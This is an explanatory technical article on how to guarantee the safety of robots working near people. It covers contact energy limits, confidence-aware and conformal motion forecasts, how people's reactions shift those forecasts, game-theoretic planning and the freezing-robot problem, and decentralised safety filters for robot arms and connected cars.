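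To test the clamping limits, the team drove the arm into a force-measuring device 100 times, across five body parts and four tool shapes, and no reading exceeded its limit. To test free contact, they had the arm strike a pendulum 145 times, and the energy passed to the pendulum was always below the set limit. The pendulum test directly measures the energy a person would receive, but it doesn't confirm the arm's calculated energy, because the arm may have kept some of that energy or lost some in the impact.

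The guarantee covers only the initial impact. If the arm clamps a hand, something else must stop it from pressing further. In the experiments, a force sensor on the gripper did this within 100 milliseconds, but the proof does not cover the sensor.

The limits are also less certain than the proof. The blunt-tool limits come from the ISO standard, while many of the sharp-tool limits come from skin-damage experiments on animal dew claws. As a result, the full table allows a wedge-shaped tool to strike a free hand with 2.0 J, four times the limit for a blunt tool.

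The contact version also assumes that the worker does not actively move into a painful contact. A hand has an effective mass of about 0.6 kg, so at 1.6 m/s it carries 0.77 J of kinetic energy, more than the 0.49 J limit. A worker who reaches quickly into a slow arm can therefore get hurt even though both are within their speed limits. A certifier might accept this, since people also bump into shelves, but the guarantee then covers only harm done by the robot, not every injury at the bench.

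*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applies the same limits to a robot in a working factory. The arm's peak energy was 0.295 J, well below the limit for a blunt blow to the hand. The analysis left out contact with the head and face, where the limit is 0.11 J. The arm slows to 70% of its normal speed near people, and it would have to slow to about 43% to meet that limit.

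### Models that lose confidence

If the worker is reaching for a tray on the side away from the robot's arm, their wrist will probably not move towards the gripper. A robot that models the worker's goal could therefore use much of the space that the speed limit rules out, but this is dangerous if the model is wrong.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed that the robot keep checking how well its model fits. The probability that a person at position x makes the movement u is proportional to

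exp(β Q(x, u))

where Q is higher for movements that take the person efficiently to the goal. The number β represents confidence in the model. At β = 0 every movement is equally likely, and at a large β only the most efficient ones are. After each observed movement, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each value of β.

A simplified version of the workbench shows the effect. Each reach covers 48 cm, either straight towards the tray or straight towards the arm. As in the paper, Q subtracts the distance moved and the distance still to go, so a reach towards the arm scores 0.96 lower. β is either 10 or 0.05, and the two values start out equally likely.

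| Observed so far | Probability that β = 10 | Predicted probability that the next reach is towards the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 24% |
| Six reaches towards the tray | 98% | 0.9% |
| Then one reach towards the arm | 0.8% | 48% |

Fisac and colleagues reject any point on a path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. After six ordinary reaches, the arm may therefore enter the space between itself and the worker. The unexpected seventh reach sharply lowers the robot's confidence in its predictions, but the worker's hand is already moving by then. A real system takes many measurements during a single reach and would react sooner, though it would still need 0.3 seconds to stop. The method therefore handles an unexpected movement less well than what follows it.

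A low-confidence prediction also differs from a worst-case one. At β = 0 the model spreads its probability evenly over the movements it contains and gives none to a movement that its designer left out, such as a lunge at 3 m/s.

The team recorded 48 walking paths from 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. In one test, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the quadcopter's map. The quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance when it updated β, its confidence in its model of how people move, and came closer to people when β was fixed at either 10 or 0.05. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

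The paper describes its plans as collision-free with high probability, but its calculation is optimistic because it uses the highest risk at any single moment as the risk for the whole path. A path with a 1% risk at each of ten moments would be counted as having a 1% risk, although its total risk could be close to 10%. Fisac and colleagues argue that constant replanning makes up for this, which is plausible for a slow quadcopter but isn't a proof.

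Later work made the predictions more robust and much faster. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) calculates where a person could go when the robot's initial assumptions about them may be wrong. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, calculate these possible positions in advance for every level of confidence, so the robot only has to look up the right set. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, simulate many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. This gives 125 predictions a second, about 300 times as fast as on an ordinary processor, and a real robot used them to drive among several people. However, one of their planners heavily penalizes a collision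 probability of 10% or more but doesn't forbid it, so it guarantees nothing if every path is risky.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) examines what happens when a robot misjudges a person. In Hu's simulation, a car meets someone crossing the road either on foot, at up to 2 m/s, or on a Segway, at up to 8 m/s. The safety filter stops allowing for Segway speeds once the car's estimated probability of a Segway falls below 20%. The simulated person had learned to move ambiguously, which kept the estimate near 50:50. Hu therefore certifies the filter only for situations where the car's inference should be reliable, using conformal prediction on simulated runs. The certified region was larger than with a standard conformal method. The equivalent at the workbench would be to stop allowing for sudden reaches once the worker seems calm, which would require evidence that this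 judgement is reliable.

### Learned forecasts with conformal sets

A forecasting network can predict a worker's movements without anyone writing down the worker's goals. Suppose its prediction for 0.3 seconds ahead was within 12 cm of the true wrist position in 95% of calibration cases. A ball of that radius has 1/64 of the volume of the 48 cm ball. The gripper could start braking 27 cm from the predicted position instead of 63 cm from the current one, and the smaller ball would fail to contain the wrist at most 5% of the time.

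In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022), a network forecasts every pedestrian's path, conformal prediction gives an error radius for each future time step, and the planner adds that radius to the distance it keeps from the forecast positions. To cover a whole run with 95% probability, the method divides the allowed 5% failure probability equally among the time steps. The guarantee assumes that the planner always finds a path that meets its constraints and that the robot's motion doesn't change how people move.

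In a test with three simulated pedestrians, the sets contained all the true positions in 498 of 500 runs. That is 99.6%, compared with the guaranteed 95%, so the sets were larger than necessary. In another test, a simulated car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians broke its distance rule in one run out of 100. The theorem allows five, but the experiment departed from the theorem in several ways, so the result is evidence about this planner and only loosely a test of the theorem. Each run had 60 steps, but the radii were calculated for 30. For each forecast length, the planner used the smallest radius found at any point in the run. It could also break the distance rule, with a penalty, when it found no other solution.

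Forecasts for a robot arm need whole bodies, not points on a floor. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, predict the three-dimensional position of every joint and put a 95% interval around each coordinate. The guarantee applies to the coordinates separately. For 13 joints with 39 coordinates, it would allow an average of about two misses at every moment, so it gives no assurance that the body as a whole is inside. (The paper also describes a stricter version for whole trajectories.)

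SPARC also scores each forecast by how unfamiliar the observed movement is. The 10% of forecasts with the highest scores had 1.79 times the average error. A robot could slow down when the score is high, though Hossain and colleagues note that this use has no formal guarantee.

The sets lose their guarantee when people start to move differently from those in the calibration data. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, address changes that the robot can measure, such as denser traffic. They train a generative model to produce forecast errors typical of the current conditions, and calibrate on those errors. They then enlarge the sets to allow for the difference between generated and real errors.

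In their simulation, two agents move along a corridor towards and alongside the robot. The agents keep to their lanes in the original data but drift sideways in ten test environments, and the robot uses their sideways speed to recognise the change. Five of the environments supplied training data for the generative model. With the 2022 method, sets calibrated on the original data often failed to contain the agents. The robot then collided often if it planned only once, but less often if it replanned constantly. The enlarged sets reached the intended 90% coverage in all ten environments, with almost no collisions.

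However, the method needs a limit on how far the generated errors are from the true ones. Rahaman and colleagues say this limit can't be known without prior knowledge. They estimate it from test data or, if there are none for the current conditions, from data for similar ones. The five environments left out of training lay between or next to the ones included, so the experiment doesn't test the method on an entirely new kind of behaviour. Each planning step also took up to half a second, in which a hand at 1.6 m/s moves 80 cm.

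The speed limit is easy to defend because a certifier can accept it without seeing any data on the workers. But with contact ruled out, even the best version completed only 59% of the arm's path. A learned set can be far smaller, which gives the robot more room to work, but its 95% figure applies only to people who move like those in the data.

Robots can avoid some stops without weakening the safety rule. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, note that arms that only adjust their speed stop repeatedly when a person works nearby. Their planner estimates how much the separation rule would slow the arm on each possible path, and switches to a faster one as the person moves. This made the arm up to 60% more efficient than standard approaches, while a separate safety module still enforced the speed limit. A learned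 forecast could also guide such a planner. As long as the safety module didn't use the forecast, a bad one would only make the arm lose time.

### Fast hands, falls and children

If the arm starts to brake when the worker's wrist is 63 cm away, the closest distance that the 1.6 m/s limit allows, and the worker lunges at it at 2 m/s, the hand reaches the gripper after 0.24 seconds, when the gripper has slowed to 0.19 m/s. If the hand moves at 3 m/s, the gripper is still moving at 0.44 m/s when they meet. With an effective mass of 4.3 kg, the gripper then has about 0.4 J of energy, just under the limit for a blunt blow to a hand but far above the limit for the face. Most of the impact comes from the hand's own speed.

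The guarantee no longer holds in either case, but the arm is already braking, so a small violation of the speed limit leads to a slow contact. A learned set offers less protection when it fails. If the arm is set to start braking 27 cm from the wrist's predicted position and the wrist goes elsewhere, the arm may not have begun to brake before contact.

Falls are harder to cover. A body in free fall exceeds 1.6 m/s after dropping 13 cm. A person who topples over speeds up more gradually, but the head can still reach several metres per second. A fall may also bring the head down between the robot arm and the bench, where the clamping limits are lowest. Falls violate the assumption that people don't move into painful contact, and a falling person isn't moving toward any goal that a behavioural model could include. Recordings of ordinary bench work are unlikely to include falls, so a conformal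 set calibrated on them could miss every fall and still have 95% coverage.

With a child, the speed limit may hold while other assumptions fail. SARA shield uses the 95th percentile of adult body measurements to decide whether a gap could clamp someone, which is cautious for a child's thinner arms, although an unusually large adult has to be registered with the system. The energy limits are a bigger problem because they come from workplace standards, which don't cover children. The factory robot with the 0.295 J peak keeps its gripper more than 0.9 m above the floor, which is one reason the analysis focused mainly on hands, arms and torsos. But a five-year-old's face is about 0.9 m above the floor, and the limit for a face is only about a third of that peak.

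*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that designers specify how a robot should recover when its assumptions about human motion fail. The workbench arm could stop whenever the tracker measures a body part moving faster than 1.6 m/s. However, the tracker can detect this speed only after the person has reached it, and the arm then still needs 0.3 seconds to stop.

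## What happens to the guarantee when people react to the robot?

A worker who sees the gripper coming may pull a hand back, wait, or hurry to reach in first. When engineers change how the arm moves, the worker's movements change too, and a forecast calibrated on the old movements may not fit the new ones.

### The circular dependency

Suppose engineers record the worker while the arm keeps half a metre away. The worker ignores it, and the forecast wrist position is within 12 cm of the true one in 95% of cases. The planner then adds only 12 cm to its clearance, which brings the arm closer. The worker starts to reach around the gripper, and the margin needed to cover 95% of cases grows to 18 cm. If the engineers recalibrate at 18 cm, the arm keeps further away, the worker relaxes, and the new figure is out of date as well, because each change to the plan changes how the worker moves.

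Interaction-driven shift occurs when a change in the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, changes how other agents behave. This breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction needs. Rahaman and colleagues' method corrects for external changes, such as denser traffic, but in interaction-driven shift, every update to the robot changes the other agents' behaviour again.

The shift can make a robot too cautious or not cautious enough. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated vehicles that avoid each other and calibrated the error sets once, as is usual. With two vehicles, the sets were supposed to miss the other vehicle at most 15% of the time but missed it only 0.3% of the time, so the robot kept needlessly far away and sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles, the sets missed 40.4% of the time, when the limit was 10%.

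### Carrying a guarantee across an update

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a correction for the person's reaction each time the robot's plan changes. They describe the robot's state x and the person's state y by two coupled equations:

x⁺ = f_X(x, u)

y⁺ = f_Y(y, x, u, ν)

Here x⁺ and y⁺ are the states one time step later, u is the robot's command, and ν is a random quantity that represents the person's intentions. The robot's state and command appear in the second equation because the person reacts to them. The engineers don't need to know f_Y, but they must assume that it has finite Lipschitz constants. The constants L_Yy, L_Yx and L_Yu limit how much the person's next state changes per unit of change in their own current state, the robot's state and the robot's command, respectively. L_Xx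 and L_Xu limit how much the robot's next state changes with its own current state and command.

Now compare two plans whose commands never differ by more than Δu. Over T steps, the same person with the same intentions is never more than β_T Δu away from where they would have been under the other plan, where

β_T = (L_Yx A_T + L_Yu) (1 + L_Yy + … + L_Yy^(T−1))

A_T = L_Xu (1 + L_Xx + … + L_Xx^(T−1))

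A_T bounds how far the robot's own path shifts per unit change in its commands. The person reacts to that shift by leaving their earlier path, and each displacement carries over into later steps.

The method proceeds in episodes. The robot carries out one fixed plan many times, and engineers record how far the person strays from a fixed forecast in each run. From these records they take a deviation q that covers the required share of runs. The value is valid for the old plan. The safety radius for the next plan must also cover the person's reaction to the change:

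r_new ≥ q + β_T × (largest change in any command)

The new commands themselves depend on r_new. To resolve this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume another constant, L_U, which limits how much the commands change per metre of radius. The product κ = β_T L_U then limits how many metres the person's path can shift for each metre of change in the radius. If κ is below 1, the smallest radius that meets the condition is

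r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ) when q ≤ r_old

r_new = (q − κ r_old) / (1 − κ) when q > r_old

The paper illustrates the idea with a car that starts with a 2 m radius around a pedestrian's predicted path. Suppose κ is 0.25 and pedestrians stay within 0.80 m of the forecast in the required share of runs. The next radius is then (0.80 + 0.25 × 2) / 1.25 = 1.04 m, which covers the measured 0.80 m and allows 0.24 m for pedestrians' reaction to the 0.96 m reduction in radius. If the deviation actually grows by 10 cm for every metre the radius shrinks, the updates are as follows.

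| Episode | Radius used | Deviation measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 0.80 m |
| 1 | 1.04 m | 0.90 m |
| 2 | 0.92 m | 0.91 m |
| 3 | 0.91 m | 0.91 m |

A car that simply adopted the measured 0.80 m would be short of the required radius by 12 cm in the next episode.

The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance from the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). That factor is 2/3 for κ = 0.25 but 2 for κ = 0.5, so in the second case the bound on the distance grows with every update. Safety doesn't depend on the radius settling, so the radius can be valid in every episode even if it keeps changing.

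The guarantee is modest. In the car test, each update came with 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs would be safe. Each episode took 1,000 runs, for a total of 20,000 over 20 episodes. The 5% chances of an unlucky calibration also add up, so after 20 updates the theorem gives no assurance that all the radii were valid. The car also commits to its plan at the start of each run and doesn't respond to what the pedestrian does.

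In that simulation, the radius settled near 0.78 m and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When the team recalibrated each time but left out the correction, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. Sets calibrated only once had a radius of about 0.54 m and also lost nearly all their coverage. The simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car, and the forecast deliberately leaves this out. The pedestrian was therefore often further from the car than predicted, so a miss was not necessarily a near-collision.

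The other test put one simulated quadcopter among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one update and to about 1 m after five, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. But κ was 0.6, too high for the convergence proof to apply. Every method tested was also safe in all runs, with or without the correction, so the test can't show that the correction prevents collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had been trained to avoid collisions and changed their behaviour little.

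### How strongly does a person react?

This method depends on β_T, and the formula for it can give very large values. The simulated car and pedestrian interact for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Even if they never come closer than 0.8 m, β_T is about 190 m for each 1 m/s of change in the car's velocity. The bound therefore allows a change of 1 cm/s to move the pedestrian by up to 1.9 m. To pass one metre further away within five seconds, the car must change its velocity by at least 0.2 m/s, so κ would be at least 38, but the update formula requires it to be below 1.

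Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They suggest instead estimating the constants by trying a range of radii and taking the steepest change in behaviour. A simulator can replay the same pedestrian with identical random numbers under two plans, but on a street engineers see each person's response to only one plan and have to infer the response to the other from different people or different days.

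People's reactions can also change abruptly. If a driver slows down slightly, a pedestrian may walk instead of waiting, which changes their path by several metres. Similarly, a worker at a workbench may be deciding whether to grab a part before or after the arm. Near such a decision, no moderate Lipschitz constant bounds the person's reaction.

The approach is easier to justify when the other agents are robots, because their designers know the controllers and can calculate the reactions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) did this for simulated robot teams. Without the correction, coverage in a formation-flying and driving task fell below its target and more robots collided with obstacles.

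### Repeating until the behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit do not need a numerical limit on the reaction. Their robot starts with no safety margin. Engineers measure the forecast errors, then move the robot's margin most of the way to the one calculated from those errors. They repeat this until the margin barely changes. If each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one, the process converges to a point where the robot's margin and the others' behaviour match. The calibration data then come from the current policy, so the usual conformal guarantee holds.

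The proof doesn't cover the rounds before that, which can be dangerous. In the two-vehicle test, a robot without a margin collided in 43% of runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start from a large radius for this reason. The sets can also seem to have converged when they haven't. With three vehicles, one version met the stopping rule after four rounds, but its sets changed again when the team let it continue.

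A version that also retrained the forecasting network in each round did better. With three vehicles, it reached the goal without a collision in 97.0% of runs, compared with 88.5% for one-time calibration. The paper reports this gain as 9.6%, which is a relative figure. Collisions fell from 2.3% to zero. With two vehicles, success rose from 90.5% to 97.0% because it got stuck less often, but collisions rose from zero to 1.5%, or three runs in 200.

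*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does the repetition in a simulator while the robot plans. The robot plans a path, simulates how a crowd would react to it, measures the forecast errors in that simulation and revises the path. It does this up to ten times before it moves, so no person encounters the earlier paths.

If the path and the simulated reactions have settled, the theorem bounds the probability of avoiding everyone from below by

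1 − α N T

where α is the permitted miss rate for one person at one moment, N is the number of people and T is the number of future moments. The main experiments used α = 0.05, ten people and five moments, which gives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. A probability is never below zero, so the theorem promises nothing in that setting. A 95% guarantee would require α = 0.001.

The measured results were better than the theorem guarantees, but they did not show a safety benefit. The sets contained a person's whole predicted path 93% of the time, compared with 85% for sets calibrated on people with no robot present. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 99 for the simpler method. The simulated people in the test also followed the same avoidance rule as those used for planning. Huang and colleagues expect actual people to behave differently from the simulated ones, and leave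 that gap to future work.

| Method | Where the data come from | When the guarantee holds | What must be true of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Repeated runs of the current plan | After every update | Their reaction has a known limit |
| Binny and Dixit | Repeated runs of the current controller | Once behaviour has settled | Their reactions let the process settle |
| Huang and colleagues | A simulated crowd | Once the plan has settled | They react like the simulated crowd |

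### The person as a player in a game

Instead of measuring the reaction after each change, a robot can include a model of it in the plan. Game theory treats the person as someone who chooses a response for their own benefit. In the version known as bilevel optimisation, the robot chooses its commands u to minimise

J_R(u, y*(u)), where y*(u) is the y that minimises J_H(y, u)

J_R is the robot's cost and J_H is the cost the designer attributes to the person, such as lost time plus discomfort at being close to the arm. The robot works out the person's best response to each plan it considers and judges the plan by the result. Other planners look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) mentions both types, along with planners that jointly forecast the paths of the robot and people.

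This handles the circular dependency in a single calculation, but the answer is only as good as J_H. Suppose the arm and the worker both head for the same parts bin. Waiting delays the arm by one second, and the designer treats a collision as equivalent to a 100-second delay. If the worker always gives way to an arm that is already moving, the best plan is to go first. If the worker fails to notice the arm with probability p, going first carries an average penalty of 100p seconds, so it is better than waiting when p is below 1%. At p = 0.5%, the arm goes first and hits the worker in an average of one encounter out of 200. With one encounter a minute, that averages 2.4 collisions in an eight-hour shift.

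The plan is optimal for the objective it was given, but no certifier would accept it. If a designer adds a hard limit on the collision probability, they then have to show that p is small for this worker on this day. A game-theoretic model alone therefore doesn't guarantee safety. A separate safety filter still can if it doesn't rely on the worker giving way.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot that never relies on people to cooperate can end up unable to move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. According to *TASC* (2026), a planner that ignores how people make room ends up classifying every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

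Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 m wide, each 1 m from a wall. If each could move in any direction at 1.6 m/s, between them they could reach any point across the corridor's width within 0.63 seconds. Better forecasts help, but they don't always find room for the robot. If five people walk abreast with 40 cm between them, a robot 60 cm wide can't fit through, even with a perfect forecast of their current course. A wide enough gap opens only when they see the robot and step aside.

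One remedy that doesn't rely on people yielding is for the robot to follow a group going the same way. *HiCrowd* (2026) does this and reports much less freezing on recorded and synthetic crowds. Another common approach is ORCA, a rule that has each of two agents make half of the swerve needed to avoid a collision. If the person doesn't make their half, the robot's half may not be enough.

Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, measured what happens when such an assumption is wrong. A simulated robot crossed a 12 m square with 20 people, who either avoided the robot or ignored it. Each entry in the table comes from 1,250 runs, and success means reaching the goal in time without a collision.

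| Robot's planner | Success if people yield | Success if nobody yields | Path length if people yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained among people who yield | 99.2% | 59.5% | 10.7 m |
| Nash equilibrium (BRNE) | 86.8% | 23.0% | 17.8 m |
| ORCA | 93.1% | 66.4% | 15.4 m |
| Trained among people who don't yield | 100% | 97.2% | 16.2 m |
| Adapts to each person's estimated behaviour | 99.3% | 95.5% | 11.0 m |

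The cautious planner travelled about 50% further than the one that counted on people to yield, but it was the safest in both crowds. In some benchmarks, a robot can't succeed by pushing through and counting on people to yield. For example, people don't react to the robot in the simulator used by *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026).

The team designed the adaptive planner in the last row. A network estimates from recent movements whether each person is responding to the robot, and the planner is less cautious near those who seem to be. It recovers most of the lost efficiency, but in a crowd where nobody yielded, it collided in 4.5% of runs, compared with 2.8% for the cautious planner. In that crowd, the network wrongly classified people as responsive 12.6% of the time. Santjoko and colleagues also tested the planner on a wheeled robot among three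 virtual pedestrians. The robot reached the goal in all 30 trials, but they gave the planner the correct label for each pedestrian instead of the network's estimate.

Their work also shows a weakness in methods that enlarge the safety margin after every forecast error. If someone steps aside unexpectedly, the forecast is wrong, but the robot has more room. Enlarging the margin would make the robot hesitate just as the person gives way.

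### Slow change

So far, only the robot has changed, and the person has kept reacting to it in the same way. But a worker at a workbench also learns. After a month of watching the arm stop every time, the worker may reach across its path to save a second or put a hand in front of it to make it wait.

In the equations of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, this means that f_Y itself changes. Their correction covers the person's response to a new plan, but it assumes that the same plan would produce the same distribution of behaviour next month. An engineer could add a further allowance for learning, but would need evidence for its size. If a worker's habits could shift their wrist by up to 1 cm a week relative to the forecast, the radius would need an extra 1 cm with weekly recalibration. With recalibration every 13 weeks, it would need an extra 13 cm, which would more than double a 12 cm radius.

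The experiments above measure collisions, travel time and forecast coverage during short encounters, and don't track how a person's trust changes over weeks. In the closest test, by Santjoko and colleagues, each simulated person had a 5% chance per time step of switching between yielding to the robot and ignoring it. The network's accuracy fell to 77.1%, from 84.6% in a mixed crowd whose members didn't switch. But the switches were random, and a worker's habits depend on what the robot has done before. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, the network distinguished avoidance from indifference with a balanced accuracy of 73.0%, where guessing would give 50%. That test covered people's reactions at the time, not how they changed with experience.

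Methods that rely on a fixed dataset are vulnerable to gradual changes in people's behaviour. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) states that its safety margins will degrade if behaviour shifts after deployment. Its robot also fell short of the intended 99% safety level in the paper's own tests, because the network that estimates the margin is imperfect.

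Adaptive conformal prediction still offers a weak guarantee under slow change, because it guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. It enlarges the prediction set after a miss and shrinks it a little after each success, so it keeps adjusting as the person's behaviour changes. But a 95% target allows 500 misses in 10,000 forecasts, even if most of them fall in the one afternoon when the worker starts reaching behind the arm.

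Assuming a worst-case limit on the worker's speed gives stronger protection. What the worker learns about the arm doesn't change how far a hand can travel in a given time at 1.6 m/s. SARA shield's no-contact guarantee therefore holds despite quick reactions and changing habits, as long as its other assumptions are true. The version that permits gentle contact also assumes that the worker doesn't move into a painful collision. Growing trust could undermine both that assumption and the speed limit, because a worker who expects the arm to stop has less reason to slow down when reaching.

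## What changes when several agents act on what each of them sees?

Two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor just wide enough for them to pass. They pass safely if each moves to its own left or each moves to its own right. If one moves left and the other right, they end up on the same side of the corridor and collide. One computer steering both robots would pick one of the two safe pairs of moves. If each robot has its own computer, neither robot can tell which direction is safe, because that depends on what the other does.

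Kim, Arcak and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety*, analyse a version in which two cars face each other and exactly one must change lanes. They start from a joint controller that lists the safe combinations of actions in each situation. In the corridor, the list is

C = { (left, left), (right, right) }

A robot that can't communicate can rule out only actions that appear in none of these pairs. Both of its actions appear, so it may choose either, and the two robots together can produce any pair in

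{left, right} × {left, right}

Two of these four pairs lead to collisions, so robots that choose at random collide half the time, even though neither takes an action that the joint controller forbids. Kim and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the vehicles' failure to negotiate, not in either vehicle alone.

Engineers can split a joint controller into independent ones only where every combination of the individually allowed actions is safe. A traffic rule such as "keep right" can ensure this by leaving (right, right) as the only allowed combination. Two robots can follow the rule without exchanging messages, but it protects each robot only if the other follows it too.

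Communication also works, but it takes time. Suppose the robots approach each other at a combined 2 m/s and need 3 m to sidestep. If they notice each other at 8 m, they have 2.5 seconds to connect and agree. For general systems, Kim and colleagues calculate this time limit by working backwards from the states that a joint controller can keep safe indefinitely. For each extra step of delay, they keep only the states from which every combination of independent choices leads to a state they kept for a delay one step shorter.

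### Dividing a barrier function

Suppose the plant adds a second arm to the workbench. The grippers must stay 30 cm apart, so h = d − 0.3, and with α(h) = 2h the distance between them may shrink by at most 2(d − 0.3) metres per second. At 50 cm, the limit is

v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0.4 m/s

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds at which the grippers approach each other. Neither controller chooses the sum. A decentralised barrier function gives each controller a share of the limit that it can enforce alone, for example v₁ ≤ 0.2 and v₂ ≤ 0.2. If both keep to their shares, the joint condition holds and neither needs to know the other's command.

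The split makes the arms slower than necessary. When the second gripper is at rest, the first could safely move at 0.4 m/s, but its share allows only 0.2 m/s. Some newer methods let neighbouring robots trade shares by exchanging auxiliary variables, but most need a fixed set of communication links. In *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies*, Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) allow links to appear and disappear as robots move in and out of range. They prove that the robots avoid collisions and stay connected as a group, provided the auxiliary variables settle much faster than the robots move.

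If a worker's hand replaces the second gripper, the worker has not agreed to stay within the other half of the limit. The robot can use only what remains of the limit after the worst the person might do. If the hand could move at 1.6 m/s, the gripper would have to retreat at 1.2 m/s to be safe.

With two people, there may be no suitable command. If two hands approach a gripper from opposite sides, each 50 cm away and moving at 0.5 m/s, retreating from one means moving towards the other. The gripper could avoid either hand alone, but it can avoid both only if the arm can move out sideways. Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020), in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, describe the same problem on a motorway, where a car surrounded by others can't avoid a collision if they all act as adversaries. Their planner avoids such positions in advance.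 Their safety calculation still treats each pair of cars separately, because a calculation for all the cars together would have too many variables.

### A filter for connected cars

In dense traffic, a car may have to share limits with about ten neighbours at once. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, November 2026) presents a decentralised filter for this case that corrects two faults in earlier filters. First, many of them look only one step ahead, so they start braking when it is already too late to stop. Second, splitting a limit in half between two cars is exact only if the controllers act continuously. With a new command every 0.1 seconds, the cars' movements interact within each step, and the two halves can add up to more than the limit.

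In the new filter, each car broadcasts its state and route. Every car then calculates how close it would come to each neighbour if both braked to a standstill along their routes. B is the smallest gap in this forecast, minus a required clearance of 10 cm. The next pair of commands must satisfy

B(next) ≥ (1 − λ) B(now)

where λ is at most 1, so B never becomes negative. If B is 4 m and λ is 0.5, the pair may use up 2 m of it. The filter divides this budget between the two cars and gives the larger part to the one approaching the other. Both measure their use of it along the same line, so the parts can't add up to more than 2 m. Braking uses none of the budget, which means that every car always has at least one permitted command.

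Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, with ten driving policies they deliberately left half-trained. Each filter completed 60 one-minute runs.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the cars lost their guaranteed safe stop | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| Best of the one-step filters | 0.25 | 60 | – |
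| Braking forecast, each limit split in half | 0 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Full braking whenever a command fails the check | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| New filter | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

A central version was just as safe, but with 20 or more cars it took longer than the 0.1 seconds available.

The proof assumes that every car runs the filter, moves as the model predicts, and broadcasts its exact state reliably and without delay. It also assumes that the cars start in a situation where they can all still stop. The theorem covers only the moments at which the cars update their commands. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m between two updates, which is 14 times the required clearance. A message that arrives one update late gives a position that is wrong by the same distance.

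Xu and colleagues also took recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a German roundabout and replaced them all with filtered cars. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, with no collisions. Most of the gain came from the filtered cars accepting smaller gaps. The recorded drivers usually let a circulating car go first if it was less than 3.9 seconds away, while the threshold for the filtered cars was 1.4 seconds.

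Such a gap is much less safe if a person is driving the circulating car. At 8.8 m/s, a car 1.4 seconds from the merge point is about 12 m away. If it starts to brake at 6 m/s² after 0.1 seconds, it can stop 5 m short of the merge point. If a human driver takes a second to react and brakes just as hard, the car reaches the merge point at 6 m/s. The recordings left out all periods with pedestrians or cyclists, and Xu and colleagues leave mixed traffic to future work.

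### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

When one robot in a group dodges an obstacle, it may crowd a second, which moves towards a third, until the disturbance comes back to the first. Even if each robot is safe as long as the others are, the group can still fail. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Wang, Liu and Jiang, November 2026) gives a condition under which such chain reactions die out.

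They describe each safety requirement by a function hᵢ that is negative when there is a shortfall. A gain γᵢⱼ limits how far hᵢ can fall because of a shortfall in hⱼ. The small-gain condition requires that, around every closed loop of robots or requirements,

γ₁₂(γ₂₃(… γᵣ₁(s) …)) > s for every s < 0

Since both sides are negative, this means a shortfall is always smaller when it returns to the arm where it started. Suppose a shortfall of 10 cm at one arm causes a shortfall of at most 6 cm at a second, and 80% of that returns to the first. These are gains of 0.6 and 0.8. The 10 cm comes back as at most 4.8 cm, then at most 2.3 cm, and keeps shrinking. With gains of 1.2 and 0.9, it can come back as 10.8 cm, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

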